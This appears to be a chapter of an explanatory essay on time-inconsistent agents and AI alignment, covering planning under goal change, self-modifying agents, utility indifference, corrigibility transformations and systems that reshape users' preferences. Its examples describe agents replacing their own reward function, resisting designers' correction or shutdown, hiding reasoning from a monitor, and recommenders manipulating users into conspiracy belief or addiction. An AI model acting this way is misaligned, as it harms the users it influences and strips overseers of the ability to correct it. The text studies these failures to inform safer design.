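These distinctions go back to Strotz's work in the 1950s and the economist Robert Pollak's in the 1960s. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail home, but their song will make him steer for the rocks. A naive Ulysses sails past untied, confident that he will stay on course. A sophisticated Ulysses with no rope foresees the danger, so he takes another route and misses the song. In Homer's story, he commits himself by blocking his crew's ears with wax and having them tie him to the mast.

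In a two-stage example, the clip agent has a supply of wire on Monday and wants as many clips as possible to exist on Wednesday. It can bend six permanent clips by hand, or load all the wire into a machine that could make ten clips on Tuesday. But on Tuesday the agent will become a minimiser. For a fee worth one clip, it can fit the machine with a timer that nobody can stop.

We start with Tuesday, when the agent minimises clips. It will leave a loaded machine switched off, so loading the machine without setting a timer produces no clips.

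| Planner | What it does on Monday | What happens on Tuesday | Value by Monday's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Loads the machine, expecting ten clips | The agent leaves the machine off | 0 |
| Sophisticated, without a timer | Bends six clips by hand | The agent can't undo them | 6 |
| Committed | Loads the machine and fits the timer | The machine makes ten clips | 9 |

The sophisticated planner can't do worse than the naive one here, because it considers what the naive plan would really lead to and rejects it. The timer is worth up to 4 clips to an agent that foresees the change, but it is worth nothing to the naive planner, which expects to run the machine anyway.

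Tuesday's function ranks these three results in the opposite order, so commitment helps the agent only if we have already decided that we should judge the results by Monday's function. Commitment also stops the agent from using what it learns later. In the earlier example of clips whose sign the agent discovers only after a delay, an agent with a timer would have missed the 3 units gained by waiting.

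### Plans that no later self will abandon

When there are many later selves, the sophisticated planner has to predict how each will respond to the ones that follow. Economists and mathematicians treat this as a game whose players are the same agent at different times. A policy is an equilibrium if no self can do better by changing its own action when all later selves follow the policy. A time-consistent agent's selves all agree, so its best plan is already an equilibrium.

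If the last day is known, we can find an equilibrium by backward induction, as long as we judge each day's choice by that day's reward function. Without a last day, backward induction has no starting point, and an equilibrium can be much worse than the best plan. For example, Pitis's agent chose each day between work and play. Its best plan was to play once and then work forever, which was worth 3.20, but it planned naively and played forever, which was worth 1.00.

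Sophistication alone doesn't help this agent if its policy can depend only on the date. Nothing it does today affects what its later selves will do, so playing today for a reward of 0.5 is always better than working for 0.3, and the only equilibrium is to play forever.

An agent can do better if its later selves remember what earlier ones did. Suppose the policy is to play on the first day and work on every later day, but to play forever once any self has broken this rule. A later self gets 3.00 if it works, but only 1.00 if it plays, because all the selves after it then play too. It therefore works, and the self on the first day gets the full 3.20. The threat is believable because playing forever is an equilibrium.

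In general we can't take it for granted that an equilibrium exists. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that one does for a wide class of endless problems in which the reward may depend on when the agent is judging as well as on what happens. Their main conditions are:

- The possible states form a list, which may be infinite.
- The agent chooses from a bounded, continuous range of actions, and small changes in its action make only small differences to rewards and probabilities.
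- Rewards may grow from state to state, but only within a fixed limit, and the process tends to drift back from states where that limit is high.
- The weights on more and more distant rewards add up to a finite number.

These conditions limit the size of rewards but not their sign, so they allow an agent whose entire utility function changes sign every day, provided that it discounts. The equilibrium may require the agent to choose at random, since earlier work found problems with finitely many states that have no equilibrium without randomness. To prove that an equilibrium exists, Cao and Wang add a small bonus for acting unpredictably, show that the altered problem has an equilibrium, and then shrink the bonus to 0.

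An agent that knows an equilibrium exists still has to find it, and a natural method is policy iteration. The agent starts with any policy, works out what each self would prefer to do if later selves followed that policy, adopts the result as the new policy, and repeats. In ordinary planning problems, every round gives a policy at least as good as the last. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, explain that this guarantee disappears when selves disagree, because the agent is then looking for a policy that no self will abandon rather than one with a higher value.

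Cao and Wang prove that the method still converges in their setting if the agent keeps the bonus for unpredictability and discounts heavily enough. They also give an example with two states and weak discounting. It has only one equilibrium, but policy iteration can end up alternating forever between two other policies.

The same idea applies when designers may replace an AI system's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines the best policy for each possible goal by assuming that the agent will pursue the new goal after a change. The best policy for each goal therefore depends on the best policies for all the others.

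### Agents that alter, neglect or protect their goals

So far the goal has been changed from outside, but an agent that can edit its own program may also be able to choose its later utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) studies an agent whose actions each have two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's utility function for the next step.

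What such an agent does depends on what it adds up. Let $V_t(s_t)$ be the score that the function held at time $t$ gives to the state at that time. (This $V$ scores a single step, unlike the $V$ in the Bellman equation.) The agent could maximise either of these sums:

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad E\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big]$$

The sum on the left is the real-time reward objective, which judges each step by the function in force at that step. The sum on the right is the initial reward objective, which judges every step by the function the agent holds at the start. Everitt and colleagues also discount later steps and let each score depend on the whole history so far, but these are the sums that matter here. They define three agents:

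- The hedonistic agent maximises the real-time reward objective.
- The ignorant agent maximises the initial reward objective, but predicts the future as if it will always follow its present policy.
- The realistic agent maximises the initial reward objective, and correctly predicts that a change to its function will change its behaviour.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that, by its original function, it scores 0.5 a step while it tries to win and would score 0.1 a step once it stopped trying. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the agent still makes a good move at the step when it edits itself.

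| Agent | Expected value if it keeps its function | Expected value if it replaces its function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent alters its goal, because a function that always returns 1 gives the highest possible total, $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent with access to such a function, whatever its original goal was. The agent then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it would care only about surviving to collect more reward.

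The ignorant agent neglects its goal. It expects to go on playing well after the edit, so it rates both options equally and could choose the one that ruins its program.

The realistic agent protects its goal because it foresees that it would play badly after the edit and get only $0.5+0.9\times1=1.4$ by its present function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its initial function in every situation it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its program.

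*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't modify its utility function if it edits itself only when this brings a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need that restriction, so their guarantee holds however the agent breaks ties, but it does require perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that the option to self-modify can harm agents with bounded rationality.

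These agents also behave differently when they can't choose the change. With the loaded machine, the ignorant agent acts like the naive planner and ends up with no clips. The realistic agent acts like the sophisticated planner, and either bends six clips by hand or pays for the timer. The hedonistic agent judges Wednesday's clips by Wednesday's function, so it is content to have none. Under both the real-time objective and the dated schedule, the cup agent should start the factory early if it gives up fewer than 50 cups by doing so. The two objectives differ once the agent can choose its later function, because only the real-time objective rewards it for lowering its standards.

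The realistic agent does best by its initial function, which is a problem if that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they intend it to learn better values over time, it will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### Whether giving up a goal can be irrational

The realistic agent keeps its goal because a later self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Many writers on AI expect almost any rational agent to do the same. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines people as instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Whether they have good reasons for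 those ends is a separate question.

Southan and colleagues conclude from the timing argument that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational, because there is no moment at which the agent goes wrong. Before it gives up the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it. Afterwards it does nothing to achieve the goal, but it no longer has that goal, so it doesn't need to take the means. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and that it can be rational to keep it for that reason, but they deny that an agent is rationally required to do so.

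In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She has failed by the standard of her old goal, but she never failed to act on it while she had it.

A critic replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and leave the wall unfinished. She knows all this and doesn't press it. The critic agrees that she does nothing irrational on the second day, but argues that she made a mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and needed to press the button to get one.

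Southan and colleagues discuss this kind of objection. They accept that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures that it will later lack the means to its goal, as Marian would be if she gave away her paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian gave away her paint, she would still want a blue wall on the second day and be unable to produce one, whereas if she lost the goal, she would never fail to achieve anything she wanted at the time. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure comes.

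Both sides agree about what Marian does, what she knows and when the wall remains unpainted. They disagree about whether falling short of a goal counts against an agent only if it still has the goal when it falls short. The answer depends on what the goal is. Suppose Marian assigns a value of 10 to a blue wall and −1 to pressing the button. If she values the wall being blue, pressing is worth 9 and not pressing is worth 0, whatever she will want tomorrow. If she only wants to avoid days on which she wishes the wall were blue and it isn't, she can do this equally well by losing interest.

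Utility functions in decision theory usually rank whole histories by what happens in them, which would make her press the button. The premise is false for an agent that maximises such a function. A paperclip maximiser that lets itself become a minimiser, when it could easily have prevented the change, chooses a history that it ranks lower at the time. The timing argument does refute the broader claim that *every* rational agent must preserve its goals, since some goals apply only while the agent has them.

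In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives a qualified defence of the usual view that agents tend to preserve their goals. Gallow uses decision theory to ask how an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random, and finds that instrumental rationality produces a bias towards preserving desires. This bias allows many exceptions, so it fits the idea that whether to preserve a goal depends on the goal.

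### Paying the agent to accept the change

A designer who expects to correct an agent's goal doesn't want the agent to protect the old goal. It would be just as bad if the agent tried to bring about the change, as the hedonistic agent does. Armstrong's method of utility indifference is meant to produce an agent that does neither.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with an AI that humans can destroy with explosives if it misbehaves. A capable AI would first disable the detonator. To prevent this, Armstrong changes how it values the worlds in which the explosives go off. Among worlds with the same history up to that point, let $U_1$ be the average utility if they go off and $U_0$ the average if they don't. The utility of each world with an explosion becomes

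$$u-U_1+U_0$$

The average is now $U_0$ either way. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the event don't depend on the event's probability, so the agent has no reason to devote any resources to the detonator.

In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong applies the same idea to a change of goals and gives two examples. Somebody who changes jobs should ask to be paid the difference in value between the two jobs, not the full value of the old one. In the second example, a donor gives £10 a day to one charity and considers a pound given to another a tenth as useful. The donor loses nothing by switching to the second charity if somebody else gives £9 a day to the first.

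Suppose the clip agent expects 100 clips if its reward function stays the same and 20 if it becomes a minimiser, because 20 already exist and it can't melt them. By its present function, the change is bad because it means 80 fewer clips. If somebody credibly promised to make 80 more clips after the change, the agent would have no reason to object to the change.

A designer can avoid making any clips by paying the agent in utility, which means adding a constant to its score after the change. The constant has to take account of the new function. For the minimiser, 20 clips score -20, so adding 80 would bring it only to 60 and it would still resist. It needs 120. If it were going to become a cup maximiser that expected 20 cups, the right constant would be 80. In general, when an agent with function $v$ changes to function $w$, its score becomes

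$$w+E(v\mid\text{no change})-E(w\mid\text{change})$$

The expected value of this score is always $E(v\mid\text{no change})$, which is 100 in the example. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing or causing the change. After the change, the added constant does not affect its choices, so it behaves like an ordinary minimiser.

The agent also doesn't prepare for its new goal. Anything that raised its later score would raise $E(w\mid\text{change})$ by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that amount. If the cup agent worked this way, it wouldn't give up a single cup to start the paperclip factory early.

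The agent also doesn't protect its old goal from its later self. In the case with the loaded machine, bending six clips by hand is worth 6 and waiting for the machine is worth 10, because the compensating reward depends on what the agent would have made if its reward function had stayed the same. So it loads the machine, becomes a minimiser and makes nothing, as the naive planner did, even though it foresaw the change. *Proper value learning through indifference* describes a case like this and accepts the result.

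A more serious defect is that the agent will bet against its own change at any odds. Suppose somebody offers it 1 extra clip if its function stays the same, but it must give up 1,000 clips if the function changes. The agent accepts even if it is almost certain that the function will change, because the extra clip raises $E(v\mid\text{no change})$ from 100 to 101, while the compensatory payment cancels any effect that losing the 1,000 clips has on its later score.

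Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this with a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair will do the same if its reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. They call this "effective disbelief" and sometimes want it, but here it lets anyone who knows about the coming change take the agent's resources for almost nothing.

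The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that can edit how it makes predictions could increase its compensating reward by overestimating what it would have achieved without the change and underestimating what it will achieve afterwards. The compensating reward applies only to changes made through a process the designers have specified. The agent still resists other changes, such as sabotage, but does nothing to ensure that the approved process leads to a good goal.

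Hudson's newer method also removes the agent's reason to resist a goal change, but doesn't need a compensating reward that depends on the new function. The agent is first given the option to refuse any update to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to block updates in other ways. Its new reward for each action is the value it would expect from that action under its original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

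In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can also make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With illustrative numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the values could be:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
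| Press the button first and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under its original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If we forbid it to refuse, it presses the button. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original up to the first request, provided the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. The designers also have to ensure that blocking updates always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The method worked in grid-world experiments where standard training produced agents that resisted. When Hudson applied it to language models through their prompts, the models disguised their reasoning from a monitor much less often.

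The transformed agent still values each action as if it will refuse the change. If Tuesday's change is an update that the agent could refuse, it loads the machine on Monday to make ten clips, then accepts the update and makes none. A paperclip maximiser that understood this wouldn't choose to be redesigned in either way, because bending six clips by hand or paying for the timer is better under its present reward function. Its designers would therefore have to build in the indifference from the start.

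## When the optimiser can change the function it is scored by

So far, each agent has had its own reward function, even if that function changed. Many AI systems get their rewards from people instead. For example, a video site's recommender system may earn a reward whenever a user clicks. If the system can affect what users like, it can earn rewards by changing their tastes as well as by satisfying them.

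Suppose the clip agent's reward each day is its owner's opinion of the clips on the shelf. The owner likes clips on Monday and Wednesday and dislikes them on Tuesday, so the agent can earn at most 20, by making ten clips on Monday, melting them before Tuesday and remaking them for Wednesday. If it can also persuade the owner on Monday night to like clips every day, it can leave ten clips on the shelf and earn 10 a day, for a total of 30. By the owner's original schedule, this plan is worth only 10.

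### A person with several reward functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models this situation as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The dynamic version has a function $R_\theta$ for each "cognitive state" $\theta$ that the person can be in, which includes anything that affects how they rate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The probability of what happens next is

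$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

so the system's action $a_t$ can change both the outside state $s$ and the person's cognitive state.

Each step can now have several scores, one from each reward function. This doesn't matter when one policy is best according to every function the person could come to have. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

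Adding the day to the state was enough to plan for a dated schedule, because the schedule gives exactly one score to ten clips on a Tuesday. When the system can change the person's reward function, adding their cognitive state to the state identifies the function they hold now, but does not settle whether that function should score the step. Using the current function gives the real-time reward objective, which is one choice among several and ignores the function the person holds when the step ends.

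The enlarged state is useful once somebody has chosen a scoring rule. Carroll and colleagues take any rule for scoring whole histories as given and prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it, if the state records everything that has happened so far and the system receives the entire score at the end.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

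| Bob's reward function | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | -100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | -100 |

In his natural state, Bob doesn't want the system to ever show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants the system to always show them to him, even if he stops believing. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

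Suppose the system maximises real-time reward and Bob starts in his natural state. He rates the first conspiracy theory at -100. By the second step he is a believer, so he rates every later one at 100. Over $H$ steps, showing him a conspiracy theory at every step gives a total reward of $-100+100(H-1)$, and doing nothing gives $10H$.

| Number of steps | Constant influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
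| 1 | -100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence is the better plan for three or more steps. Bob's natural function would score the ten-step plan at -1,000, but the real-time objective uses that function only for the first step.

The real-time objective can rank influencing a person above inaction even when the person opposes the influence both before and after it. Suppose the person's original function gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and their influenced function gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Inaction scores 5 more than influence under both functions. But over three steps, inaction earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns $0+20+25=45$.

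The second function is the first with 20 added, so by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem both express the same preferences. The system changes the person only to collect the extra 20. That might be a good reason to change the person if the numbers measured happiness, but numbers derived from someone's preferences between actions don't show that the person is happier.

### Long horizons and short ones

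Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It covers finite problems without chance events, in which the person has two possible reward functions and one action permanently switches the person from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch.

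This is because the cost of the switch is finite, while the gain continues at every later step. If the switch costs 1,000 in lost reward and then earns an extra 0.5 per step, it pays for itself after 2,000 steps. (Bob's case isn't covered, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar.)

A short horizon therefore removes some reasons to influence people. It also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system plans for. However, it can make the system overlook later harm from its influence. Suppose a news story earns 5 from a user and clickbait earns 8, but clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, so that at the next step a news story earns only 1 and more clickbait earns 0. Suppose also that one news story restores the user's trust. A system that considers only the current step alternates between clickbait and news and earns 8, 1, 8, 1, an average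 of 4.5. It would average 5 by always showing news.

If the system looks two steps ahead, its best plan is news followed by clickbait, which earns 13, while clickbait followed by news earns only 9. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it always shows news and keeps postponing the clickbait. An earlier agent never collected its reward because it kept postponing, but here the user benefits. If there were a fixed last step, the system would show clickbait then, because it would have no later reward to lose.

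YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to reveal the harm clickbait does may also be long enough for a system to learn that it can make users addicted. In another example, influencing someone gives a reward of 1 at every step, while leaving them alone gives 0.5, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. After one to five steps, the totals for leaving them alone are 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5, compared with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for influence. Influence is therefore better for any odd number of steps and worse for any even number. Both options average 1 per step in the long run, so the theorem doesn't apply.

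It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender might choose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. It makes only one choice at a time, but the prediction depends on what it will recommend later. Carroll and colleagues show that if its designers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

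### How the initial function can also cause a change

We could avoid scoring with functions that the system can alter by scoring every step with the function that the person held at the start. Under this initial reward objective, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Learning his preferences again every month might not help, since Bob would keep asking for conspiracy theories.

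Optimising the initial objective can also change a person's function, as in their example of Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will dislike it.

Derek's original function favours his being a poet, so an assistant that maximises it gets him to write and keeps him writing. Being a poet changes his function, and under the new one each step is worth -10, so twenty steps are worth -200. The assistant would do the same if each step were worth -1,000, because it maximises only the original function. It has no reason to seek or prevent the change, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what Derek wants now. An agent that protects its own goal, by contrast, does so to make sure it will keep acting on that goal.

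### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several use inaction as a baseline, meaning what would have happened if the system had always done nothing.

| Objective | How it scores a history | Motive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the function the person holds at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people to functions that give higher scores |
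| Final reward | Every step by the function the person holds at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier objections, so it favours influencing Bob even for one step |
| Initial reward | Every step by the function the person holds at the start | A system that ignores changes should have no reason to cause them | Locks in early views, and can still cause changes |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the functions the person might have held by then under inaction, weighted by probability | People can develop without the system steering them | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
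| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the person's functions must develop as they would under inaction | This rules out influence completely | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by the current function | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change it | Still favours influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
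| Privileged reward | Every step by one chosen function | One function may be the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single score: every function must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better by one function without being worse by another | No version of the person should be worse off because the system exists | If the functions disagree enough, only inaction qualifies |

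The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. ParetoUD doesn't need a common scale for the different functions, because it never adds one function's score to another's. It also permits some influence on which function a person ends up with. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could encourage either career. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor thinks remaining stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career, but not to do nothing.

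In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The next table shows what seven of the objectives recommend over a horizon of several steps if Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired. It omits the privileged objective, whose recommendation depends on which reward function is chosen.

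| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News until the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
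| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Alternate clickbait and news | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Under the final objective, the assistant oddly keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, so that he becomes ambitious again and looks back with approval on all the time he spent as a poet. The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harm in the first three examples, but only by making the assistant choose inaction every time (showing news counts as inaction here).

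Existing AI systems roughly fit some of these objectives. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of complete responses, which is closer to final reward because a response can flatter or persuade people before they rate it.

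Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Comparing eight objectives doesn't rule out that another would work, but their comparison of Bob with Diana also applies to objectives outside those eight. The two problems have exactly the same numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers can leave Bob alone and also nudge Diana. This includes Pettigrew's weighted average, which leaves both alone if the original function's weight is above about 0.65 and influences both if it is lower.

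We could avoid this result by deciding that the trainer should respect Diana's wishes while she is tired, and then the same rule would suit both people. Or we could add information to the model that distinguishes conspiracy theories from exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on leaving such information out, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice.

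### Whether the examples depend on the numbers

The numbers in these examples are invented, and a defender of real-time reward could object that the problem comes from how they were chosen. If believing in conspiracy theories really gives Bob 100 per step, perhaps the system should make him a believer. If making him one would be terrible by his natural function, the first step should score far below -100, and the penalty should grow with the horizon.

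Carroll and colleagues reply that the second suggestion amounts to strategic voting between Bob's two selves. Over ten steps, natural Bob can block the influence by rating the first step below -800, since the nine later steps earn 900 and inaction earns 100. But influenced Bob could then rate each of his steps at 200, which would force natural Bob below -1,700, and neither self has a reason to stop escalating. They also argue that a system would plausibly learn numbers like the original ones by asking Bob in each state to rate its possible actions.

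This is a good answer to the suggestion that the penalty should grow. The first suggestion is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that 100 units for one Bob are worth as much as 100 for the other. The real-time total has no clear meaning without a common scale, so the defender needs this assumption more than the critics do. One plausible set of numbers is enough to show that an objective can fail, but these examples don't show how often it would fail in practice, which depends on the numbers.

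### How much people's judgements shift

A system that learns from people's ratings also has to distinguish a real change of view from an unreliable answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. People took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

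People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Each time they did, the difference in value between the two patients changed sign. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and measured how often two sessions' models agreed beyond what chance would produce. Splitting participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

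| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed their importance |

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a comparison hard, when they used more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. But people with fixed preferences would also change their answers more often in hard cases. In the standard model the researchers use to measure difficulty, the probability of choosing patient A depends on how far A's score exceeds B's. A person with fixed preferences chooses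 A 95% of the time if the difference is 3, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5.

Agreement between two sessions' models fell as the time between the sessions grew, which is better evidence of real change because pure noise would be equally large after two days or eight. However, the correlation was only -0.12. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the cumulative change in feature importance since the first session also grew over time, with a correlation of 0.74. But a cumulative measure like this can only rise, so the difference between groups is more informative than the correlation itself.

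The researchers acknowledge that choices alone can't explain why somebody changed, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. People who come to rely on fewer features may be tired, in which case an AI system should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what matters to them, in which case it should follow their later answers. The study lasted days, not years, and its participants weren't doctors making real decisions.

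Models trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse the more questions had passed since training.

No AI system was trying to influence these participants, but a system that controlled when to ask could exploit even purely random variation in people's answers. Suppose someone gives the answer that suits the system 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. If the system can ask up to five times and stop when it gets that answer, it succeeds with probability $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%, without changing the person's preferences.

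### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints:

- Inner coherence: conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values stays below a set total.
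- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person doesn't regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape the person's preferences aren't expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

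Reflective endorsement does little to protect Bob, because by the end he is a believer and approves of what the system did. The final reward objective has the same weakness. Epistemic integrity is more useful because it distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. The model includes people's beliefs as well as their preferences, so a system that convinces Bob of false theories breaks this constraint, while a trainer who gets Diana off the couch need not break it. But many changes involve no factual error, such as taking up a new hobby or coming to care more about one political cause than another.

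The third constraint applies to these cases too. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\pi_0$ the baseline policy and $d$ a measure of distance between preferences. The constraint requires

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\leq\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every }t,\qquad \sum_t\Delta(t)\leq B$$

so $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at each step and $B$ is an "influence budget" for the whole period. If natural Bob is at 0, influenced Bob is at 1 and the baseline is inaction, constant influence produces a gap of 1 at every step after the first. A limit of 0.1 forbids it.

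The formula has two weaknesses. First, it compares averages. A system that picks one user in ten at random and turns them into a complete conspiracy theorist has an average gap of only 0.1, so it stays within the limit. A system that pushes half its users towards one extreme and half towards the other could have no gap. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference in the probabilities of the reward functions that a person goes through, which would count both cases as influence.

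Second, Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.1, a sudden jump of 0.1 is allowed, while a drift of 0.01 a day breaks the limit on the eleventh day. To limit speed, the constraint would have to cap how much this distance grows from one step to the next.

Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD is too cautious because inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable. Taylor's case shows that this alone doesn't make it too cautious, since inaction loses to any policy that some version of the person prefers and none opposes. ParetoUD is cautious when the versions disagree. An influence budget permits more in those cases, because it allows some changes that one version opposes. With a budget of 0, the system may not move people's average preferences at all, which is close to the constrained real-time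 objective. With a very large budget, this constraint has no effect. Somebody has to choose a budget in between, and the proposal also leaves open the distance measure, the other limits and the baseline.

The baseline matters most when people's preferences would develop badly without help. If the baseline is inaction, the budget restricts a system that helps an addict stop wanting a drug as tightly as one that makes a healthy person start wanting it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem and suggest that in education the baseline could be what a human tutor would do. For the addict, it could be what a good addiction counsellor would do. The system could then help the addict quit, but only because whoever chose the counsellor had already decided that quitting was good.
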